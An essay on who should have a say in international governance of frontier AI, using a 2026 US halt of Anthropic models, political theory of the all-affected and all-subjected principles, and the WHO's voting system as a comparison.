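# Representation and accountability in international bodies for governing frontier AI

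## Who decides about frontier AI and who lives with the results

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can do many jobs, such as writing software, drafting contracts, answering medical questions and looking for security holes in other people's code. A handful of companies make frontier models. The United States and China are the *deciding states* because their governments can in practice permit, limit or stop this work. The *affected population* is everyone whose interests a decision about frontier AI changes, wherever they live. About four in five people worldwide live outside the deciding states.

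Most proposals for an international body respond to the mismatch between who decides about frontier AI and who lives with the results. No such body yet has power over frontier models, though the United Nations has set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Finland and Norway lead a call for control of the most advanced systems. Anyone designing such a body has to settle who gets a seat, how much each vote counts, and who can penalise the body when it does its job badly.

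### Companies, chips and governments

Frontier models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, so computing capacity ("compute") is a fair first guide to who can build them. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. All five are American companies or parts of them. The margins of error are wide (DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million), so ranking OpenAI above DeepMind is close to a guess.

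These developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest likely goes to smaller developers and to uses such as recommendation feeds and image generators. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's count, which misses some chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, partly from these firms.

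Location matters too, because a government has power over data centres on its own soil. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%, roughly.

China is much closer to the United States when we count models instead of chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 "notable" models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 models on the worldwide list. But Epoch AI's staff pick the models by hand, "notable" is a wider class than "frontier", and a small model counts as much as the largest, so the chip figures are probably the better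 guide to who can reach the frontier. Chip production is another chokepoint, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the AI Index.

The United States showed its legal power over developers on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and gave no specifics about the security concern. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's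 advanced AI models* (2026), the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

It is unclear whether the department had the authority. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown finds no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person on these grounds. It also cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that industry had relied on for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

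China governs AI through standing rules. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes China's interim measures on generative AI services and its labelling rules as part of a safety assessment system that the country is still building.

Governments do not run frontier AI from day to day, though. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect* that a few private companies largely decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, while states keep their powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves. The June episode fits that description well, since Anthropic had built and released the models on its own judgement and a single letter was enough to remove them.

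### Three decisions an international body might take

A **release standard** sets the tests a model must pass before the public can use it. Today the developer mostly decides. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Commerce Department, test models before release, according to the James Madison Institute. An executive order of June 2, 2026 told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to design a process by which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that a mandatory regime would need just such a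 benchmark. In August the administration reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers the framework voluntary in name only.

People outside the deciding states can benefit a good deal from a standard like this without paying for it. If testers catch a model that writes working attack code, a bank in Nairobi is safer too. But people outside those states have no influence over the choice of tests. A benchmark of cyber capabilities does not measure how a model treats a user who writes in Khmer, and most governments cannot find out for themselves. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, write from Southeast Asia, where regulators often cannot evaluate a frontier model. They argue that this is everyone's problem,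 because no one will respond to or remedy harms that local authorities cannot detect.

A **halt** stops the development or use of a model once it crosses a capability threshold, a set level of skill at something dangerous. The June order is the nearest real case, though it did not require Anthropic to stop training anything and involved no threshold. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the decision to a report, apparently from Amazon, of a way around the models' safeguards, and finds no formal test behind it. The worry was still serious because, by Mayer Brown's account, the bypass gave access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

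Thieves in any country can exploit flaws of that kind, so a justified halt protects people everywhere. But customers everywhere also lose the tool, in this case within hours, even if the halt is unjustified. People abroad can therefore be harmed if Washington fails to order a necessary halt or orders an unnecessary one. They could not have demanded this halt if Washington had ignored the report, nor could they contest it once Washington had acted.

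An **access rule** determines who may use an existing model. On June 26 the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" have Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited number of government-vetted entities. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts that OpenAI did so under pressure and said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

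Of the three decisions, this one divides insiders from outsiders most sharply. An electricity company in Ohio could use Mythos 5 to find the holes in its own systems if it was on the list, but a company in Ghana with the same software could not. The rule gave the Ghanaian company some protection, since fewer attackers had the model. Whether that protection makes up for the lost access depends on how soon attackers get something equivalent elsewhere. Excluded countries can also turn to other suppliers, and RANE expects such limits to help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, has warned that AI must not create new divides and has asked countries of the Global South to make sure that their concerns "do not get deprioritised", Outlook India reported.

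### Who has been in the room

Arguments about exclusion most often cite a count from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The advisory body took seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many each of the 193 UN member states had joined. Seven states were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 were party to none.

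The seven initiatives were the OECD and G20 AI principles (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024), a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024). A state counted as a party only if it had endorsed the relevant text itself; membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough. The gaps follow a clear regional pattern.

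| UN regional group | States in the group | States party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

The finding that seven states joined all seven texts is weaker than it sounds. One of the texts is a statement by G7 ministers, and the G7 has seven members, so no more than seven states could have joined them all. The number of states that joined none, 118, is more informative, but it counts countries rather than people. China and India are not among the 118 because both belong to the G20. Some of the 118 are also active in the technology, since slides by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI place nine of them among the top 60 AI nations.

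The count leaves out regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, where excluded states were most likely to appear. It also doesn't distinguish between states that drafted a text and states that signed it on the last day. Signing is also very different from deciding. Canada and Italy have a perfect score, yet neither could have stopped or restored Fable 5, while China, a deciding state, is missing from the top row.

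The advisory body expected its analysis to be out of date within months, and participation has since widened. The nearest later figure comes from the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, whose declaration had 91 endorsers a few days after the meeting, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) lists the United States, China and the European Union among them. The figure covers a single text rather than updating the count for the seven, and it includes international organisations as well as countries. Even if every endorser were a state, 102 of the UN's 193 members would not have endorsed the declaration. Its principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*.

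### Kinds of body, and three words that people run together

An *intergovernmental organisation* is a body of member states, which create it by agreement; the review *International AI Institutions* gives the World Health Organization as an example. A *small group of states*, such as the G7, is a looser coalition without a founding charter. In a *multistakeholder body*, companies, experts, civil society and sometimes states share in the decisions. An *expert panel* consists of people chosen for their knowledge, who usually only advise.

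The labels can mislead. Businesses and trade unions attend the plenary of the Global Partnership on AI, but the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists them as observers without decision-making power, so their presence does not make it a multistakeholder body under the definition above. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* says that the body's 39 members came from 33 countries but all served in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their countries.

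*Representation* means acting for others, either with their authorisation or because one's job is to advance their interests. *Accountability* means that some actors can judge others by a standard, get the information they need to do so, and impose penalties. *Legitimacy* is the right to make rules that others have reason to respect. *Perceived legitimacy* is the belief, which can be wrong, that a body has this right.

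A body can have representation, accountability or a legal basis without having the other two. Suppose every region of the world elects a delegate to run an office that tests frontier models and issues bans on their release. The office is representative, but it is not accountable if the delegates meet in secret and nobody can remove them, and its bans have no legal basis if no treaty or law authorizes them.

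If a single government ran the office, courts could demand its files and the legislature could dismiss its director, so the office would be accountable at home. But it would not represent anyone abroad, and nobody abroad would have agreed to obey it. The Commerce Department was close to this position in June. It is accountable to American law, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada is suing to overturn the order, partly on the ground that it exceeds the government's statutory powers.

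In a third version, every state ratifies a treaty that appoints scientists to the office and requires them to follow the evidence and advance nobody's interests. The treaty gives them the right to decide, but they represent no one, and if it provides no way to review or dismiss them, they are accountable to no one either. Many people would object that such an office could not keep its right to rule for long. They may well be right, but that would mean legitimacy depends on accountability over time, and the two would still need to be checked separately.

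## Does being affected by a decision give a right to take part in it?

The usual case for giving the affected population a share in decisions about frontier AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have a claim to a say in any decision that significantly affects their interests.
2. Decisions about frontier AI significantly affect people in nearly every country.
3. Most of those people have no say in the deciding states.
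4. So most of those people have a claim to a say that they lack.

Premise 1 is the *all-affected principle*. It rests on a common intuition, which Warren (2017) describes in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, that people without a say are likely to be subject to forces they can barely control. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) apply the principle to AI in *Position: The Right to AI*, holding that every individual and community affected by AI systems is entitled to help shape and govern them.

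Premise 2 is plausible for the three sample decisions (a release standard, a halt and an access rule), because each changes what people abroad can use or what attackers can use against them. The effect is much larger for some people than for others.

Premise 3 is true of votes, though living in a deciding state does not guarantee a vote. Chinese citizens, for example, cannot remove their national leaders at an election. Outsiders do have other kinds of influence. Their governments can bargain with Washington, and customers can change supplier. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, count the ability to leave as a form of power, but they think it can replace a voice only when the group is large and anonymous and the decision need not reflect people's interests in much detail. A hospital in Lima that cancels its subscription to a model is still exposed to criminals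 who use the same model.

Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 1 and what counts as a "say". In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz (2024) takes a say to mean a vote or some other direct influence on the decision. She points out that a kind monarch could consider everyone's interests and let them plead their case, and still keep all the power.

### Decisions that belong to somebody

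Taken literally, premise 1 is false. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice matters a great deal to all four, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. In another of his examples, Arturo Toscanini's orchestra made good money only while he conducted it. Most of the players would probably have ended up in worse jobs if he retired, but that gave them no vote on his retirement. Nozick also imagines someone who lends a bus to a group for a year. The borrowers build their lives around it and then claim a say in what happens to it. He thinks the claim has no merit, even if they kept the bus in good repair.

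A business that has built its work around a rented AI model is in much the same position as the borrowers. If the developer retires the model, the business suffers, but on Nozick's reasoning it gets no vote on the decision. He does allow that the owner may have a duty to consider the effects on others.

The comparison is weaker for other decisions. Nozick's examples work because the decider has a right to decide, and he excludes acts that violate other people's rights, such as killing and theft. A developer that releases a model that helps criminals empty bank accounts does not commit the theft itself, but its right to release the model is less clear than the woman's right to marry. The June 2026 case also differs from Nozick's bus example, because the company wanted to go on serving users abroad and a government stopped it. Anyone who uses Nozick to defend the government has to show that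 a state may decide alone whom its companies serve abroad.

Stilz extends Nozick's point from individuals to organisations and peoples. The 35,315 applicants Harvard turned down in 2016 outnumbered its students and faculty, so if they had been given votes on admissions, they could have admitted themselves. The Navajo Nation may choose the language of its elementary schools, even though English teachers and textbook sellers have an interest in the choice. Duties of justice limit all such rights to decide, and Harvard may not reject people because of their race. But within those limits, Stilz argues, who takes part depends on these rights and very little on who is affected.

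*Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024) makes a good objection to Nozick: his story of the woman and her suitors leaves out the background rules. American law in the early 1970s did not let the woman marry another woman, so other people had narrowed her options before any suitor appeared. Frontier AI companies likewise control their models under property, contract and export laws that people abroad had no part in writing. Telling those people that the decision belongs to the company, or to the US government, only restates the rules they are complaining about.

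This argument applies to the rules that assign the right to decide, where outsiders' claim to take part looks stronger. It does not give them a vote on every model. Stilz replies that some rights should survive even a worldwide vote, including the self-government of peoples like the Navajo. It is much more doubtful that exclusive control over a technology with worldwide effects is a right of that kind.

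### Affected by which outcome?

Premise 1, that being affected by a decision gives a right to take part in it, is circular even with an exception for decisions within somebody's rights. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group. The philosopher Robert Goodin set out this problem in a 2007 article, and Lagerspetz (2015) reconstructs the argument in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*.

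If only people whose situation a decision actually changes may take part in it, nobody can know who is entitled to vote until the decision has been made. Suppose an office that tests frontier models can fund one more language test and must choose between Khmer and Amharic. A Khmer test would change things only for Khmer speakers, and an Amharic test only for Amharic speakers. Perversely, the speakers whose language was not chosen would have had no right to object, because their situation did not change.

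The access rule of June 26 had the same effect. A Ghanaian electricity company had no access to Mythos 5 the day before or the day after. If we count only actual changes, the rule did not affect the company, and we exclude the people with the strongest complaint.

One repair is to include everyone whom any available option would affect, which brings in both groups of speakers. But somebody chose those two options, and the same money could have paid for a test in Quechua or a search for flaws in hospital software. Whoever controls the agenda could shut people out by never listing the option that would help them. So Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. Almost any decision has some possible outcome that would affect almost everyone, which leads him to a worldwide electorate that votes on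 everything.

Goodin admits that this may be politically impossible, and even undesirable while people care so little about distant strangers. But he argues that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz uses the example of a thousand affected people and a million unaffected ones to object that real voters with little at stake follow prejudices and meddlesome preferences.

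Goodin's argument has a problem even if the million do toss coins, because their votes will typically favor one side by around 1,000. A unanimous thousand would therefore lose about 16% of the time. If the thousand split 600 to 400, the larger side would lose about 42% of the time.

Lagerspetz raises a more serious objection: people wanted to use the all-affected principle to decide where to draw the boundary of a decision-making group, and Goodin's version has no boundaries. Any workable body has to leave people out, and the principle doesn't help in choosing whom. Nor is a larger body necessarily better, because the reasons against a vote of all humanity may also be reasons against a vote of half of it, so an AI body with a hundred member states is not automatically closer to the ideal than one with thirty.

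Outsiders can still use Goodin's argument for a narrower purpose. If he is right about agendas, officials cannot dismiss the Ghanaian company by saying they were considering only American infrastructure.

### Two rivals

Under the *all-subjected principle*, only people whom a rule binds or coerces have a claim to help make it. Lagerspetz finds this principle in the French Revolution, when Olympe de Gouges argued that since women could be executed, they should also be able to enter the legislature.

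Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, bases his argument on personal autonomy, which requires certain mental capacities, an adequate range of options, and independence from other people's will. He argues that coercion sometimes damages the first two and always damages independence, so those who coerce owe a justification to the people they coerce. Liberal theory requires only that those people could accept the justification, while democratic theory also requires that they have a real opportunity to take part in the decision.

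Abizadeh counts both threats and physical force as coercion. States use them against foreigners at their borders, so he concludes that foreigners have a claim to a say in border policy. He says this argument rests on a narrower principle than the all-affected principle.

David Miller replied that immigration controls are not coercive, and Abizadeh answered him in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010). *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* contains a still narrower principle, which covers only people who are subject to a state's coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. That would exclude tourists, and perhaps a foreign engineer working on a short visa at an American AI company.

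Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose instead that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the choice between the available options affects how well their life goes. Money is too narrow a measure of a stake, and strong feelings about the decision aren't enough to give someone one. People with no stake get no power, and equal votes are right where stakes are roughly equal, as in most national elections. Their argument rests partly on respect, because a person with a lot to lose has reason to feel insulted when people who barely care can outvote her.

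They also prove a small theorem about the results of weighted voting. Let *I*(*x*) be how well a person fares under option *x*, and let *f* convert this into a score that gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. In a choice between *x* and *y*, each person's vote has the weight |*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|, which is how much the choice changes that person's score. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the higher total score always wins. This is because the weights on the winning side add up to what its supporters gain, and this sum is larger than the weights on the losing side, which add up to what its opponents lose.

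Suppose first that *f* leaves the numbers unchanged. If all votes are equal, two people who would each gain 1 point from *x* outvote a third who would lose 5. With weighted votes, the third person wins by 5 to 2, and the group avoids a net loss of 3. Now suppose *f* is the square root. Someone who rises from 4 to 9 points has a score that rises from 2 to 3, and someone who rises from 64 to 81 has a score that rises from 8 to 9. Their votes weigh the same, although the better-off person gains 17 points and the worse-off person gains 5.

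Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that measuring people's stakes would not make voting pointless, because we can often tell how much a choice matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. This reply is fair for a new road through a village but less convincing for frontier AI, where experts disagree about how dangerous a model is, and so about how much anyone has at stake. Whoever settled that disagreement would hold much of the power. Stakes also depend on the options under consideration, so whoever sets the agenda changes everyone's weight in the decision, which is again the problem Goodin raised. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer the principle as a general guideline and do not insist on exact proportions.

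### Where the three principles disagree

The table applies each principle to the sample decisions. It separates a halt that one state orders from a halt under a worldwide treaty because the all-subjected principle has very different implications for them.

| Decision | All-affected (Goodin's version) | All-subjected | In proportion to stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release standard | Nearly everyone | Developers and others under the law that sets the standard | Most weight for people whom a missed danger would hurt most |
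| Halt by one state | Nearly everyone | The developer and others under that state's law | Most weight for people most exposed to misuse or most dependent on the model |
| Halt under a worldwide treaty | Nearly everyone | Everyone whom the treaty binds | Same as for a halt by one state |
| Access rule | Nearly everyone, including those refused | Sellers whom the rule restricts, but probably not those refused | Most weight for people with weak defences and no substitute |

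The three principles differ most over access, because refusing access affects outsiders without binding them. The June rule restricted whom Anthropic could serve but placed no obligations on the Ghanaian company. Under the all-subjected principle, Anthropic therefore has a claim to a say and the Ghanaian company does not, even if attackers later shut down its network through a vulnerability that Mythos 5 would have found. Under the other two principles the company has a claim, and if its defences are poor, proportional influence would probably give it more weight than it would give a well-protected company in Ohio.

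Abizadeh's definition of coercion makes the all-subjected verdict less certain than it seems. He calls an act coercive if it directly deprives a person of options she would otherwise have had. A government arguably does this to a foreign buyer when it forbids a willing seller to deal with her. But if this is coercion, so are most trade restrictions, and the all-subjected principle is no longer very narrow. The case is easier when a company itself decides not to sell in a country, since nobody has coerced the customers there.

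The all-subjected principle gives people a claim to help decide on a halt to frontier AI development if the halt binds them, whatever its effects on them. A treaty that banned training above some capability threshold would bind a would-be developer in Brazil as firmly as one in California, so Brazilians would have a claim to help write it, even if nobody in Brazil was close to building such a model. If the US government ordered only its own companies to stop, Brazilians would have no such claim, although they might lose the same tools on the same day. A state could therefore avoid giving outsiders a say by acting alone, which is a strong reason to doubt that being bound is the only basis for a right to take part.

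The all-affected principle and proportional influence can distribute power differently in votes on release standards. A test of how a model treats users who write in Khmer matters mainly to Khmer speakers. They would be a tiny minority in a worldwide vote with equal weights, but would hold most of the power if votes were weighted by stake. In a vote on whether to test models for the ability to help someone start a pandemic, stakes are close to equal everywhere, so the weights would be too. The right weights therefore change from one test to the next, and a permanent board with fixed seats would find it very hard to match those changes.

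In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) distinguish the procedure for making rules from the outcomes of those rules, and find that most ethical work on global AI governance starts from outcomes. They draw on an earlier argument by two members of the group, Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, that AI governance is democratically legitimate only if the decision process is open to democratic influence. A release standard that caught every dangerous model could fail this test if one ministry wrote it alone.

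Tallberg and colleagues have a looser idea of a say than Stilz does, since they accept either indirect influence through representatives or direct influence through open consultation. They think it far from certain that the public will have even this much influence, because multinational companies and private standard-setters are so prominent in AI governance.

Coercion also matters in Erman and Furendal's account. Google and the European Union have both said that AI should not reinforce biases, but a company's ethics guidelines don't coerce anyone, while the EU can enforce its laws. Erman and Furendal argue that it may matter a great deal which kind of body adopts a rule and what authority it has to do so. Tallberg and colleagues leave open whether different kinds of decision need different standards. The contrast between a treaty that binds everyone and an access rule that only leaves people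 out suggests that they do.

### Can an international body be democratic?

Even if people abroad have a claim to a say, it may be impossible to give them one through an international organisation. Dahl (1999), in *Can international organizations be democratic?*, argued that such organisations cannot be democratic because they are bureaucratic, cut off from democratic institutions at home, and involve little participation by ordinary citizens. Each person's participation also counts for less as the electorate grows. Frontier AI adds the problem of secrecy, since citizens cannot debate a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, whichever body runs it.

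Goodin replies in *Global democracy* (2010) that people who dismiss global democracy as unrealistic usually picture one person, one vote, as in a directly elected second chamber of the United Nations. Within countries, mass voting came late. The early steps were to limit the sovereign's arbitrary power and to make the sovereign accountable to somebody else, at first only a few people. An AI body could make similar progress without an election, for example by obliging the United States to give other governments an explanation for a halt. This reply leaves much of what Dahl says about the present unchallenged, and nothing guarantees that accountability to a few governments would grow into accountability to their citizens.

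Dahl's worry also applies more to some people than to others. Americans who hand decisions to an international body give up some of the control they now have through elections. Ghanaians already have no control over the US Commerce Department, though their own government would lose some freedom if the body's rules bound it. A body might also have a right to rule without being democratic in Dahl's sense, a possibility Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane address in their standard for global institutions.

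### Remedies other than a vote

A vote can also be a poor way to protect people. Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose fumes drift into Bolivia. If 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians vote together on emissions, and nearly all the Peruvians put jobs first, the Bolivians will be outvoted and the pollution will continue. A commission that hears both sides and lets the Bolivians appeal might protect them better, even though it gives them no vote.

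Stilz distinguishes a duty to weigh the interests of affected people from a duty to give them influence over the decision. She accepts the first, as nearly every moral theory does, but doubts that the second would currently produce fairer results on a global scale. A related proposal in *Defining the demos* is to limit what a group may do to outsiders instead of giving those outsiders votes. For frontier AI, such a limit might forbid the release of a model that fails certain tests, regardless of who lives near the data centre.

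Consultation is probably the easiest remedy. It suits release standards, since Khmer speakers can tell testers about failures that testers would miss, but it is too slow for a halt that takes effect within hours. Mushkani and colleagues also warn that organisers can invite people to take part and then ignore them. They use Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. They report that AI projects usually get no higher than informing or consultation, both of which Arnstein classed as tokenism.

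Compensation makes sense for losses that can be measured in money, such as a subscription cut off by an unjustified halt. Tallberg and colleagues raise a larger version of the problem, in which people who lose their jobs to AI may bear much of the harm without sharing in the benefits. Some scholars have proposed spreading developers' profits more widely. But no payment would make up for a disaster that killed large numbers of people. Compensation also requires someone with the power to force payment from the state that made the decision or from its companies.

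A right to contest would let outsiders demand reasons for a decision and have an independent body review it. This fits access rules well, since the Ghanaian company could argue that it runs critical infrastructure just as the company in Ohio does, and the Commerce Department would have to answer. For halts, the right would also have to cover inaction, because an ordinary appeal can challenge only a decision that has been made. If officials ignored a warning, outsiders would need a way to force the question onto the agenda. According to Goodin's argument, they lack that power when others choose the options.

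## One state, one vote: the World Health Organization

The most familiar way to give outsiders a say is to give every state one vote. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has done this since 1948. It is a fair comparison for frontier AI because a disease that starts in one country can spread to all the others, while companies in a few countries make most of the vaccines and medicines. WHO's members have also argued for decades about what an equal vote is worth.

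### How WHO makes decisions

Every member has one vote in the World Health Assembly, which meets in Geneva each May. A simple majority is enough for most decisions. Treaties and changes to WHO's constitution need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a member that abstains does not count as voting.

A WHO treaty binds only the states that ratify it. But on a short list of subjects, such as quarantine and the labelling of medicines, the Assembly can adopt regulations that bind all member states except those that object before a deadline.

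The main example is the International Health Regulations, which oblige states to tell WHO about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The latest amendments took effect for most states on September 19, 2025. They give WHO no new powers, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries. Eleven states still opted out, including Brazil, Canada, Germany and the United States. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve new obligations first, but the American objection was political. The US health department's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (HHS, 2025) claimed that WHO would be able to order lockdowns and travel restrictions. That is wrong, since WHO can only recommend such measures. A news report carried by Mutu Pelayanan Kesehatan, an Indonesian health site, also notes that nothing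 in the amendments overrides national sovereignty.

An AI body with an opt-out rule could apply a release standard in a hundred or more countries without waiting for each to ratify it. But the rule works best when governments have no strong view, and the states whose participation matters most would have strong views about any release standard. If the United States and China both opted out, almost every frontier model would be exempt.

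WHO's Director-General can declare an international health emergency without a vote of the members. He has to consult the government of the affected country first, but he doesn't need its agreement. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, he asks a committee of experts for its view and then decides.

In May 2026 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, moved even faster. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records eight confirmed cases and 80 suspected deaths in one province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and two confirmed cases in Uganda. Tedros declared an emergency on May 17, after consulting both governments but before convening the experts, which no Director-General had done before (WHO, 2026). The experts met two days later and agreed with him.

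The declaration came with advice against closing borders or restricting travel and trade, because restrictions push people towards unmonitored crossings. The next day the United States began barring certain foreigners who had recently been in the region, according to CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States*. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) reports that Jordan, Bahrain and Canada also imposed bans. By July the United States was keeping even its own citizens in Congo off commercial flights home. The European Union saw no evidence for extra border measures.

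A similar power would be useful for halting a dangerous AI model, since nearly 200 governments cannot debate and vote within hours. But the head of an AI body could only issue a warning, and the United States could ignore it as easily as it ignored the WHO's advice on travel.

An alarm would still help people abroad, who in June 2026 had no independent judgement of how dangerous Anthropic's models were. WHO may also act on reports from unofficial sources, and a government then has 24 hours to give an initial reply and share the public health information it has. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the US government would have had a day to respond to questions about the bypass that led to its order.

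### Whom an equal vote represents

The Assembly gives votes to states, rather than to the people who have claims under the all-affected principle. The table shows how far a state's share of votes can differ from its share of population. It uses the latest United Nations estimates of 2023 populations for the UN's 193 members. WHO's membership differs by only a few states.

| UN members | Votes | People (millions) | Share of humanity |
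|---|---|---|---|
| The 7 largest | 7 | 4,172 | 51.6% |
| The 129 smallest (a two-thirds majority) | 129 | 703 | 8.7% |
| The 97 smallest (a simple majority) | 97 | 278 | 3.4% |
| The 65 smallest (enough to block a two-thirds majority) | 65 | 76 | 0.9% |

If every state voted, governments representing 3.4% of the world's population could pass an ordinary resolution, and governments representing less than 1% could block a treaty. India has about 146,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, but each country has one vote.

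These are worst cases. The 97 smallest states include Austria, Israel, Kuwait, Laos and Tuvalu, which have no common programme, and the Assembly usually decides by consensus. There is also a case for equal votes that doesn't depend on population. If peoples have a right to govern themselves, as Stilz argues, a small country needs some protection from being outvoted by large ones. If votes were proportional to population, India and China would together hold 35% of them, and China would have about four times as many as the United States.

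Equal votes in the Assembly do not give states equal influence in the rest of WHO. The Assembly elects 34 states, each of which designates one member of the Executive Board. Members must be technically qualified in health, but according to WHO they have explicitly served as representatives of their states since 1998. The Board also narrows the candidates for Director-General to three, and Health Policy Watch's *China to Join WHO Executive Board* (2026) describes would-be candidates courting the countries about to take seats on it.

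Board seats go to regions, but not in proportion to population. The South-East Asia region, which includes India and Bangladesh, has about 22% of the world's people and three seats. The European region, which stretches to Central Asia, has about 12% and eight seats. That is roughly 600 million people per seat in South-East Asia and 120 million in Europe. Europe also has a rule that permanent members of the UN Security Council may sit on the Board for three years out of every six. Britain and France benefit from it, but Russia does not and has complained that Britain deprived it of a seat, as Health Policy Watch reported after the May 2026 Assembly.

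Taiwan's 23 million people have no vote in WHO because Taiwan is not a member of it or of the UN. They outnumber the combined population of the 45 smallest UN members. Their exclusion would matter even more in an AI body, given Taiwan's role in chipmaking.

A deeper problem is that governments cast the votes, and many of them do not answer to their own people. North Korea sat on the Executive Board until 2026. Its delegate was formally there to advance North Koreans' interests, but they could not choose, question or remove him. Weighting votes by population would not fix this, because an unelected government with a large population would just get more votes.

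The one-state-one-vote rule may do less damage in health than it would in AI. Even a dictator usually wants to stop an epidemic, if only because it could reach the capital. But the same government may want a frontier model to watch its critics, which would set its interests against its people's. An access rule that most governments approved could give ministries powerful tools while ordinary users got nothing.

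Excluding unelected governments would require somebody to decide which governments qualify, and China probably wouldn't, leaving the body without one of the two deciding states. The people of the excluded countries would also lose whatever protection membership gave them. Two more modest remedies are to make delegates explain their votes in public and to reserve some seats for people outside government, but neither gives North Koreans a way to remove their delegate.

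### What money does to equal votes

The Assembly sets WHO's priorities, but the staff can do only the work that somebody pays for. Members' compulsory dues, which depend mainly on the size of a country's economy, have long supplied less than a fifth of WHO's income. The rest is voluntary, and donors decide what most of it is spent on. For years polio eradication was one of WHO's largest programmes, partly because donors were willing to fund it.

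In 2022 and 2023, the United States gave WHO a total of about $1.3 billion in dues and voluntary funds. Germany gave around $860 million and the Gates Foundation around $830 million. The foundation has no vote in the Assembly, but it had far more influence over what WHO did than most voting states.

The members have tried to correct this. In 2022 they agreed to raise dues in steps to half of the 2022–23 core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. They have since approved two rises of 20%, a combined increase of 44%. Dues carry no earmarks, so the Assembly's votes should count for more as dues make up a larger share of the budget, though a large contributor can still threaten to leave.

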